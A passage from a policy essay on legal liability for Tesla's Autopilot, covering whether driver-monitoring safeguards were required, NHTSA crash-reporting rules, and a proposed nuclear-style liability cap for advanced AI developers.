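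It is also reasonable to require more safeguards in a car with Autopilot than in one without it. A system that steers for long periods gives drivers a new reason to stop watching the road, so its maker is responsible for a danger that an ordinary car does not create. Two of the three disputed safeguards already existed in a driver assistance system that GM introduced in 2017, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Such safeguards were not yet common in 2019, as the Chamber says, but US courts have long held that following common practice is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. That was a negligence case, and Florida's product liability rules differ,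 but the reasoning applies well to a cheap safeguard against a known danger.

The Chamber's worry about hindsight is stronger, but courts could address much of it by reserving punitive damages for companies that had a specific warning before the harm and no reasonable explanation for ignoring it. Its preference for regulators would be easier to accept if they had more staff, better data and the power to act faster. In 2019 there was no federal performance standard for systems like Autopilot, so Tesla's compliance with the existing rules is little evidence that the design was safe. Carmakers have also asked for looser reporting rules. Their trade group wanted five business days instead of five calendar days to report a serious crash, but NHTSA refused.

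Kierans and colleagues propose a compromise for developers of the most advanced AI, modeled on US nuclear law. A federal body would certify companies that document their risks and how they decided to handle them, and in return the law would cap their liability. This would give companies a reason to look for flaws and write them down. But victims or taxpayers would bear the cost of any damage above the cap. The cap would also protect a company that documented a known flaw and didn't fix it, unless the certificate required it to act.
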